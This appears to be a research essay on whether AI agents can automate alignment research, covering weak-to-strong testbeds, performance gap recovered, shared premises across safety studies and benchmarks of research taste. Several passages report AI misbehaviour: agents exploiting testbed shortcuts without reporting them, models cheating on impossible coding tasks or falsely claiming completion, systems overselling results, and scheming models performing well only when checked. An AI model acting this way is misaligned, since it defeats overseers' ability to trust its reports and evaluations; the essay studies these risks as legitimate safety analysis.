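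More benchmarks also can't remove an error that all of them share. Suppose each benchmark's error, the D in the earlier model, has a variance of 1, with half specific to that benchmark and half common to all. Averaging four benchmarks reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. Averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505, nearly all of it from the shared error. The first few benchmarks therefore provide most of the possible reduction.

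The August tests all looked for faults that people had already described, mostly in short exchanges. They left out faults that might emerge only over days of independent work. Claude models also proposed the methods, reviewed the code, and ran and judged the audits. If these models tend to overlook the same subtle kind of deception, the agents won't try to correct it and the auditor won't penalise it. Some of the benchmarks use fixed rules instead of an AI judge, which helps, but only for behaviour that a rule can recognise. Auditors from other developers would help too, though models from different companies share many mistakes.

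These gaps matter most when someone treats the results as evidence that a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce badly misleading safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. A safety case built on ten hidden benchmarks, a set of audits and improvements on ten failures would look thorough, but it would provide little evidence about an eleventh failure that nobody had thought to test.

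The study also did not test whether the improvements last. Developers often train models further with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, which might weaken or reverse what a model learned from a few thousand examples about honesty. Researchers could measure this by training the corrected models on other tasks and repeating the benchmarks and audits. They could also make persistence part of the score. In one of the Arcadia Impact runs, agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and the score depended on whether the behaviour survived a fixed amount of further training.

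## Can progress on a scored problem help with problems that cannot be scored?

Much of alignment research has no benchmark. Wen and colleagues see two ways that agents working on scored problems could still help with unscored ones. The agents could free people to work on those problems, or they could find a weak-to-strong method good enough to train AI on them.

### Freeing people's time

Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that researchers can spend more time on "vaguer, riskier bets". Researchers could also use agents to find out how far an idea would get with a given amount of computing, which now takes a lot of human work. The agents' logs record every failed attempt, which published papers usually leave out, so other researchers can avoid repeating them.

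This argument requires little of the testbed, because people working on the same testbed would have faced the same disanalogies. The agents only have to do the work about as well as people would and save more time than it takes to check the results.

The savings could be large. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small part of alignment researchers' time. If they take up a tenth, automating everything else would allow up to ten times as many projects, though people would then spend all their time on these decisions. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

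But extra time only helps if people can make progress on the vaguer problems, and Leike's team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

### The bootstrapping argument

The more ambitious hope is that agents could find a method for training AI to judge fuzzy work. Leike gave this as the reason for choosing weak-to-strong supervision for the April experiment: progress would let agents work on problems where people can provide only weak supervision. Based on Anthropic's account, the argument runs roughly as follows:

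1. Agents find a method that raises performance gap recovered (PGR) on a testbed with known answers.
2. The method also works on other tasks with known answers.
3. Researchers apply it to a fuzzy task, such as scoping a research project. People provide the weak labels, nobody has the correct ones, and the trained model ends up better at the task than those people.
4. Agents trained this way can evaluate progress on fuzzy problems, and so can work on them.

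The agents completed step 1 in April. Step 2 succeeded only in part, because their methods carried over unevenly.

The argument depends most on step 3, the first step at which nobody can tell whether the method has worked, because calculating PGR requires correct answers. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of research plans and pick the better plan in 70 of them. A student trained on their choices disagrees with them about 30 pairs. If people were wrong about all 30, the student is right about all 100 pairs. If people were right about all 30, the student is right about only 40 pairs. Without the correct answers, the researchers would see 30 disagreements in either case and could not tell which had occurred.

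The disanalogies also matter most at this step. A model that has read many reviews of research may learn to predict what a reviewer would say instead of which plan is better. It may be easier for the model to pick up on whether a plan sounds rigorous than whether it would work, and for some pairs of plans, there may be no better one. Success on mathematics and code is weak evidence that a method can handle these problems, because those testbeds mostly excluded them.

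The student's initial preferences about research plans may also be too weak to use, as Claude Sonnet 4's were in the EM posterior trial.

### Leike's way around fuzzy tasks

Leike considers automated alignment research itself a hard fuzzy task, but doesn't think it has to wait for a general solution to such tasks. He thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. They could still understand its work because it would be in their own field. That AI could then work out how to align more capable ones, provided that people could have done so themselves.

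*Alignment is not solved* suggests several ways to make up for an AI's poor research taste. Researchers could train it on examples of good taste, or let it try many ideas and filter the results. They could have it replicate the most interesting findings many times. They could also write a scoring rubric, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit.

Readers raised several objections in the comments:

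- **Fuzzy judgements are everywhere.** An agent that writes ordinary research code also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can check all of these decisions. Leike replied that most of them matter little, but agreed that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points.
- **Human examples will run out.** Models learn how to explain a proof, say, from people who have explained proofs, and such examples become less useful as models surpass people. Leike answered that a human-level researcher needs little generalisation beyond human ability, and that going much further would be the automated researcher's problem.
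- **An agent's taste may become impossible to explain.** An agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could develop good instincts that it can't put into words. People would have to follow them blindly or give up much of the speed.
- **PGR may miss the point.** One reader accepted that researchers can calculate PGR for scalable oversight, but doubted that it reflects what makes the problem hard.

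Replication, one of Leike's remedies, would not expose a flaw in the testbed. Reading the agents' work may also be harder than Leike's plan suggests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. This happens mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program, as much of alignment research is.

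### Using experiments to learn whom to trust

In April 2025, a year before Anthropic's experiment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, made a related argument that doesn't depend on finding one general method. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measure improved. Raising PGR is an example.
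- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. This is fuzzier, but new experiments and mathematics keep correcting mistakes.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about it, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

Alignment research includes all three. Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to test and improve ways of evaluating conceptual work. People can evaluate a piece of work directly, perhaps with AI help, or evaluate the process that produced it. For example, a reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask whether its authors are reputable and whether other physicists have reviewed it. Similarly, people can ask whether an AI behaves as well on tasks they can't check as on tasks they can.

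Weak-to-strong research can provide evidence about whether progress on scored problems helps with problems that cannot be scored. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that training on level 2 would carry over to level 3. The inference fails if the model is scheming and does well on level 2 only because it knows people can check.

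Anthropic's argument succeeds only if the winning method works on fuzzy tasks. Under Carlsmith's argument, failures are useful too, because they show when not to trust a method. By that standard, one method's failure on code and the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 were among the most useful results of the April study. But such findings don't raise an agent's PGR. Researchers could instead score agents on how accurately they predict a method's performance on a new task before anyone runs the test. This would still be a crisp problem, and it would reward knowledge about generalisation.

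Carlsmith doubts that AI help can always make up for a lack of expertise. A large team of average crowd workers would probably struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, even if AI systems split up the task and debated it for them. But Carlsmith's immediate goal is AI that matches top human researchers, and evaluating work at that level should be much easier than evaluating superhuman work.

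### Why a training proxy is hard to validate

Bowkis and colleagues respond to such hopes by distinguishing the true task, which people want an agent to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

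An agent that learns to predict these results may also come to understand what makes models behave honestly, which would help it design new experiments. But if models can easily recognise the existing tests and are honest only when they do, the agent could predict every result correctly and still design experiments with the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a training proxy is no better than the evaluations it is built on.

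They see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict when skill at the proxy will carry over to the true task, which is what Carlsmith's programme aims for. Or they could learn to evaluate that task directly, for example through scalable oversight.

The second option makes the bootstrapping argument circular. The weak-to-strong method was supposed to provide reliable judgements on fuzzy tasks, but researchers need such judgements to check whether the method worked.

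Some people expect that training models on a growing range of checkable tasks will also improve their work on tasks that are hard to check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested a mild version of this idea with Qwen3-4B-Base, the student model in the April testbed. They trained copies of the model on 5,000 prompts each, then had each copy answer open-ended requests and measured how often an AI judge preferred its replies to a reference model's, adjusting for length.

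| Training | Preferred replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics, with answers checked by a program | 29.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat requests, scored by a reward model | 61.2% | 79.2% |

Training on checkable answers helped with open-ended requests, but the gain was limited. A model that others had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%. The larger gain required a reward model trained on human preferences. This works for chat because people can usually tell which reply they prefer. For hard fuzzy tasks, a reward model would also learn people's mistakes.

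### Tasks that only experts can judge

Researchers can partly avoid the circularity by testing methods on fuzzy tasks whose answers somebody knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such tasks, one of which is work that only experts can judge, as in sandwiching.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate, in which two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers, with non-experts as judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

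Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. A researcher who used only Claude Sonnet 4 in place of people might have rejected a method that helps people. However, these AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they were not weak supervisors as the people were. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps AI judges when they label a stronger model's answers for training.

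The questions in Carro and colleagues' study were obscure rather than fuzzy. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) comes closer to fuzzy work. In it, non-experts guide a model on software projects that they cannot fully specify or check, and experts then judge how well the result matches what the user wanted.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applied expert judgement to alignment research itself. AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. At first they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for ratings given after discussion and with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points out of five left 92 pairs, on which estimated agreement was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts'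 choice on 60% of those pairs.

The filtering makes the labels more reliable by removing the closest calls, which may be the ones where people most need help. A model with better judgement than the experts would also lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The experts may not have given their best judgement either, since one reader of *TASTE* estimated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The same reader added that the models had little chance to think and could not search the web.

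The set is also too small for hill-climbing. Suppose a weak supervisor scored 60% on it and the ceiling was 77%. With 92 pairs, the student's accuracy would have a standard error of about 5 points, enough to move PGR by 0.3. Reducing that shift to 0.1 would take more than 800 pairs.

More importantly, expert judgement cannot stand in for the truth when experts are systematically wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether. A method could pass every test of this kind by getting non-experts to judge as the experts do, even where the experts are mistaken.

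### Research that has already finished

The other source Bowkis and colleagues suggest is research finished after a model's training data ends. The model can try to predict the results or continue the project from its early notes. Experiments supply the answer, so a model can be right where experts would have been wrong. If the research is new enough, the answers cannot have leaked into pretraining.

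*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) used four recent safety papers to test whether models can plan the rest of a study. The models saw only each paper's main finding and had up to 64 attempts to propose the missing experiments. Together, they recovered all eight experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. Five of those seven concerned a single technique, so a model that did not think of it would miss all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers.

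These scores measure how closely a proposal resembles what the researchers did, but different experiments might have been just as good. A proposal also counted as a match even if the model predicted the opposite result. The test therefore covers choosing experiments, but not the harder task of working out what their results imply. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it compares models' ideas with the problems researchers pursued in 2026.

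*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) evaluated models' choices of experiments without treating a published paper as the only right path. Six models proposed 415 follow-up experiments to seven language-processing papers and ranked them, and a separate AI agent attempted every one, including those ranked last. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first experiment each model wrote down. The drawback of this design is that its results again depend on AI judges.

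Leakage is also hard to rule out. In the safety-paper test, the experimenters checked for it by asking models whether they recognised each paper. They at first reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper that came out two months after the model's release, but later accepted that this was a poor check. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) looked for leakage in a benchmark of research ideas from 2022 and 2023. Its check flagged current models as recognising 72% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel, but only 33% of those rated least novel. A model could therefore score well by treating familiar ideas as the good ones.

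Each substitute removes some differences from superhuman supervision and adds others:

| | Tasks only experts can judge | Finished research |
|---|---|---|
| Removes | The small model in the human role, and the need for a simple answer key | The reliance on expert opinion, and leaked answers if the research is new enough |
| Adds | Experts' mistakes counted as truth, and a bias towards clear-cut cases | A bias towards published work, and several good paths of which the record shows one |
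| Leaves in place | AI that outperforms every expert | Questions that no experiment has settled |

Researchers could test step 3 directly using finished research. They could ask people to predict the results of recent studies, such as which of two training methods made a model more honest. They could then take a model that had not seen the results, train it on those predictions with one of the April methods, and compare its answers with what the studies found. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar experiment for comparing training proxies, and suggest using older models because their training data predates more of the research.

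As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test of the agents' methods. A good result would be the first evidence that they can improve on human judgement about research. It would still apply only to questions that an experiment can settle, and it may be too late by the time an experiment can show whether a superhuman AI will behave well once people rely on it.

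## Who would notice that the testbed asks the wrong question?

Before an agent can work on a vague problem, someone has to formulate it by deciding what will stand in for the real situation and what counts as success. In weak-to-strong research, a small model stands in for the human supervisor, and success means a high performance gap recovered (PGR). If this formulation leaves out what makes superhuman models hard to supervise, every method is tested with the same omission. The scores will not show the problem, so either people or agents have to notice it.

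### How a formulation stays fixed

Wen and colleagues changed only part of the 2023 weak-to-strong formulation. They used new models and data and accepted more kinds of methods than Burns and colleagues had, but they kept PGR as the metric and a small model in the role of the human supervisor. They took their four baselines from earlier papers, gave the agents working code for them, and released the whole testbed for others to build on.

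Each of these steps has good reasons behind it. A shared score makes results comparable, and nobody gains from rewriting the same training code. But researchers who reuse the package also adopt the decisions behind it. A researcher who replaced the small model with people would lose the comparison with the score of 0.97 and most of the speed.

Earlier literature has a similar effect. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, four "librarian" agents surveyed known methods before each search began. Every proposal then had to come with a short paper that cited at least five earlier works and described the motivation, training objective, data and settings. The paper did not have to discuss doubts about the benchmarks.

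Wen and colleagues suggest training later agents on the logs of earlier searches. This could carry the testbed's formulation of the problem into later research. A method counts as a failure in these logs if it did not raise PGR with two particular models. Reinforcement learning mostly failed in April, perhaps only because the student was small. An agent trained on the logs might avoid reinforcement learning even with a student large enough to benefit, unless the logs made clear that the result depended on model size.

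### Ten studies, one premise

Waiting for many studies to agree can fail to catch a bad formulation. Bowkis and colleagues explain why by considering how researchers would combine all their evidence into one estimate of the probability that a new AI is scheming. That estimate can be badly wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

In their example, ten papers each find evidence that an AI is not scheming, but all ten rely on the persona selection model. According to this theory, training picks out one character from the many that a model learned to imitate in pretraining. If the theory is wrong, none of the ten papers provides good evidence that the AI is not scheming.

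A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI is scheming. Each study is 80% reliable, meaning that it reaches the right verdict 80% of the time whether or not the AI is scheming, and all ten find no scheming. If the studies are independent, each one multiplies the odds of safety by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the final odds are

4¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000 to 1

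If all ten verdicts instead depend entirely on one premise with an 80% chance of being true, the studies are either all right or all wrong, and ten of them provide no more evidence than one. The odds against the AI scheming are then 4 to 1, which leaves a 20% chance that it is.

The premise does not have to be that shaky. The last column below assumes a 5% chance that the premise fails in a way that makes every study find no scheming. It also assumes that if the premise holds, the studies are independent and 80% reliable.

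| Studies, all finding no scheming | Chance of scheming if independent | If one premise decides every verdict | If there is a 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 20% | 25% |

If the studies might share a blind spot, ten unanimous studies are less reassuring than three. When each study is wrong a fifth of the time, ten independent studies of a safe AI would all find it safe only 11% of the time. Perfect agreement is therefore a reason to suspect that the studies would have given the same result whether or not the AI was safe.

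The five published April methods, for example, raised PGR to between 0.62 and 0.93. This is good evidence that agents can raise the score, but much weaker evidence about supervising superhuman models, because all five results depend on the assumption that learning from a small Qwen model is like learning from a person.

Shared premises can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues trace them to the agents (which may have the same weights and training data), to biases that human reviewers share, and to methods and concepts that a whole field uses. Checking papers two at a time is not enough, because a group can be dependent even when no two of its members are correlated. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

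Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new AI learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

Automation makes this harder by producing far more papers to compare. An agent could pick out the few that matter most, but then the assessment would depend on the agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. The agent would be scored on how well another agent, seeing only the new studies, could predict the conclusions of the old ones. This would make the evidence easier to read, but a premise shared by all the old studies could easily end up in the new ones, since the score measures agreement with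 the old conclusions.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Many of the mistakes current models make are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from early 2026 in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task. The developers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. No one knows with similar certainty whether a testbed captures the problem of supervising superhuman models.

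The risk grows if agents also devise the metrics. Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage of automation in which agents would come up with whole research paradigms, including ideas like weak-to-strong generalization and metrics like PGR, while people would judge the output much as a funding body judges its grants. They expect an agent's metric to be more likely than a person's to contain a flaw that reviewers overlook.

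Methods selected with a flawed metric would also seem to support one another, when all they had in common was the metric.

### Would people discount the evidence?

Readers of the paper disagreed about how serious the problem is. One thought that even Bowkis and colleagues underestimated it, because they picture research as improving an AI against a well-defined set of evaluations and say little about how researchers formulate problems.

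This reader compared the situation to finance before 2008. Analysts priced bundles of loans with the Gaussian copula, a formula for how likely borrowers are to default together, and estimated the correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was accurate for that period, but the overall position was disastrous once prices fell. Testing the models on held-back data would probably not have helped, because that data came from the same period. The April agents' shortcuts survived the second test sets for mathematics and code for much the same reason.

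The reader's other example was aviation, where aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had checked that the automation met its specification, but it was researchers from another field, human factors, who asked whether pilots understood what it was doing. This supports bringing in outsiders, but these outsiders asked only after aircraft had crashed, and with superhuman AI we would want to find such problems before an accident.

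A second reader expected less drastic consequences, because people know that AI-made research contains mistakes and will give it less weight. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones would. The main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence. People would stay close to their earlier beliefs, and might look badly calibrated to anyone who had started from different ones.

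Discounting helps, but a fixed discount does not solve the problem of shared premises. Suppose readers count each AI-made study as a tenth of a study. If ten studies rest entirely on one premise, readers correctly conclude that the chance of scheming is 20%. If agents then produce 90 more studies on the same premise, readers will count the hundred as ten independent studies and conclude that the chance is one in a million, when the correct answer is still 20%. To discount properly, readers would need to know which studies share a premise, and they are likely to miss this.

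Better tools might help researchers notice flaws that several studies share. One participant in the discussion had built prototypes of an interface that lists each study's hypothesis, replication script, and any assumptions or datasets it shares with other studies. If three projects used a dataset that turned out to be faulty, a reader would see at once that all three were in doubt. The participant had not yet found a version useful enough to replace their ordinary way of working.

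### Searching for missing cases

A third reader, who works on verifying systems such as robots, thought that part of the problem was more tractable than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field list the ways situations can vary and measure which combinations their tests have covered. They also work with AI to keep searching for kinds of variation missing from the list, which are often obvious in hindsight. The field also has methods for checking the checker.

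For weak-to-strong research, the list could start with the three conveniences that Canavan and colleagues removed: truth is the most salient feature, the two labels are equally common, and every question has an answer. Each can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. A search on a single dataset covers one of them, and a table would show the other seven as gaps. Adding whether the supervisor is a person or a model would double the number to 16.

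The reader acknowledged that coverage does not show whether a testbed is relevant to alignment or help combine correlated evidence, and that no search can prove the list is complete. The method also works poorly when a system behaves differently because it is being measured. Still, it turns part of a vague worry into a task that people can schedule and agents can help with.

### Do agents look beyond the given problem?

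In the searches so far, agents have stayed close to established methods, though some people hope they will produce new formulations by inventing the concepts that a theory of alignment needs. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy were of one type, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure.

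For two other failures, however, the agents began with ordinary fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation once it scored better. Restricting the search to novel methods also raised the winning method's novelty rating, from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human researchers' ideas were rated 36 and 41, slightly below the winners of the agents' unrestricted searches, so a preference for familiar methods is not unique to AI.

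Human guidance made no measurable difference to scores either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 searches that started from ideas written by human researchers with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may no longer need such guidance, but also point out that the experiment does not test whether human ideas help at all, because the agents in both groups had read the same literature.

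The comparison also calls for caution because it used the fixed score, and the researchers' task was to propose methods for given benchmarks. It would not have credited a researcher whose best contribution would have been to point out that the benchmarks missed the most dangerous kind of sycophancy.

All of these results concern new methods for a given problem, not doubts about the problem itself. The best sign that agents can find faults in a formulation is that they cheated in April, using shortcuts that relied on real flaws in the testbed that none of the researchers had foreseen. The agents had an incentive to exploit these flaws for higher scores, but none to report them. Scoring some agents on the flaws they document might produce a useful list of disanalogies, at least of the kind that a program can exploit.

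### Judging which research is worth doing

An agent that could recognise unpromising research might also recognise a poor testbed. In AI safety, the clearest test of the first ability is *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues' comparison of research proposals. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models but fell short of human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. The margins of error were about ±10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little.

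Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap, and point out that Fable 5 scored 69% instead of 60% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. They also found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. A judge that does this would tend to favour research that fits the question as posed, regardless of whether the question is worth asking.

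The researchers had an advantage in the comparison because they had discussed the proposals in pairs and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

Benchmarks in other areas suggest that models are better at designing studies than at choosing what to study. On *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments for a fixed research problem, but the benchmark does not measure the choice of problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared both skills in political economy and found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

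The pattern is not uniform. *IdeaTaste*, which covers more than 90,000 proposals by six models, found that agents matched human researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. But it gives higher scores to proposals that resemble published work, so a model that rightly rejected a field's favourite question would score badly.

### Six days with an open question

Choosing between proposals takes minutes, but researchers often discover that they have asked the wrong question only after weeks of work on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by giving agents six days to work on a research question. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and received the central question of one of two unpublished papers, $3,000 of access to the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who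 had written the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers earned clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and began with directions much like those of the original researchers. They then rejected these ideas based on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

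The agents in this study knew something was wrong. They had to send their drafts for AI review, and over dozens of rounds the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. So even an agent that notices a bad formulation might describe the problem in a limitations section and carry on.

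Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, though the marks were so low that this probably didn't change the verdict. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them. The agents also received their questions from people, so the study shows how they handle a failing design but not whether they would have rejected a bad question.

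### Revising the testbed

For now, changing the formulation is mostly up to people. Burns and colleagues called for repeated redesign of their own setup in 2023. Setting a date for each revision in advance would help, because the agents' results are unlikely to prompt one. Scores rise during a search whether the testbed is good or bad, and rising scores give people a reason to keep the testbed as it is.

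A revision would be most informative if it changed one thing at a time, such as replacing the small supervisor with people or adding questions that have no answer. Researchers could then rerun the five published April methods and the four baselines. If the methods ranked in the same order, the change would probably matter little for choosing between them; otherwise, researchers would have found a wrong ranking before anyone relied on it. The main drawback of revising the testbed is that new results are harder to compare with earlier ones, and rerunning old methods would preserve some of that comparability.

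Wen and colleagues think evaluation design is the new bottleneck in alignment research. They recommend that agents search for methods across several domains and datasets, and that researchers then test those methods on entirely new ones. Their main concern is overfitting, which is narrower than whether the testbed measures the right thing. A method could work on every new chat, math and code dataset and still depend on a supervisor whose mistakes are unlike a person's.

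People also need to understand the winning methods, because that is often how they find out what a method depends on. Anyone who reads the EM posterior recipe, for example, can see that it needs a strong model that already makes useful predictions before training. Wen and colleagues expect agents that optimise only for results to eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and suggest training agents to keep their work legible.

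Researchers could test directly whether anyone would notice a wrong question. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The hidden error could be in how the problem is formulated. For instance, the organisers could build a preference testbed whose "correct" answers secretly depend on reply length, ask agents to raise PGR on it, and count how many agents and reviewers object before the score reaches 0.9.
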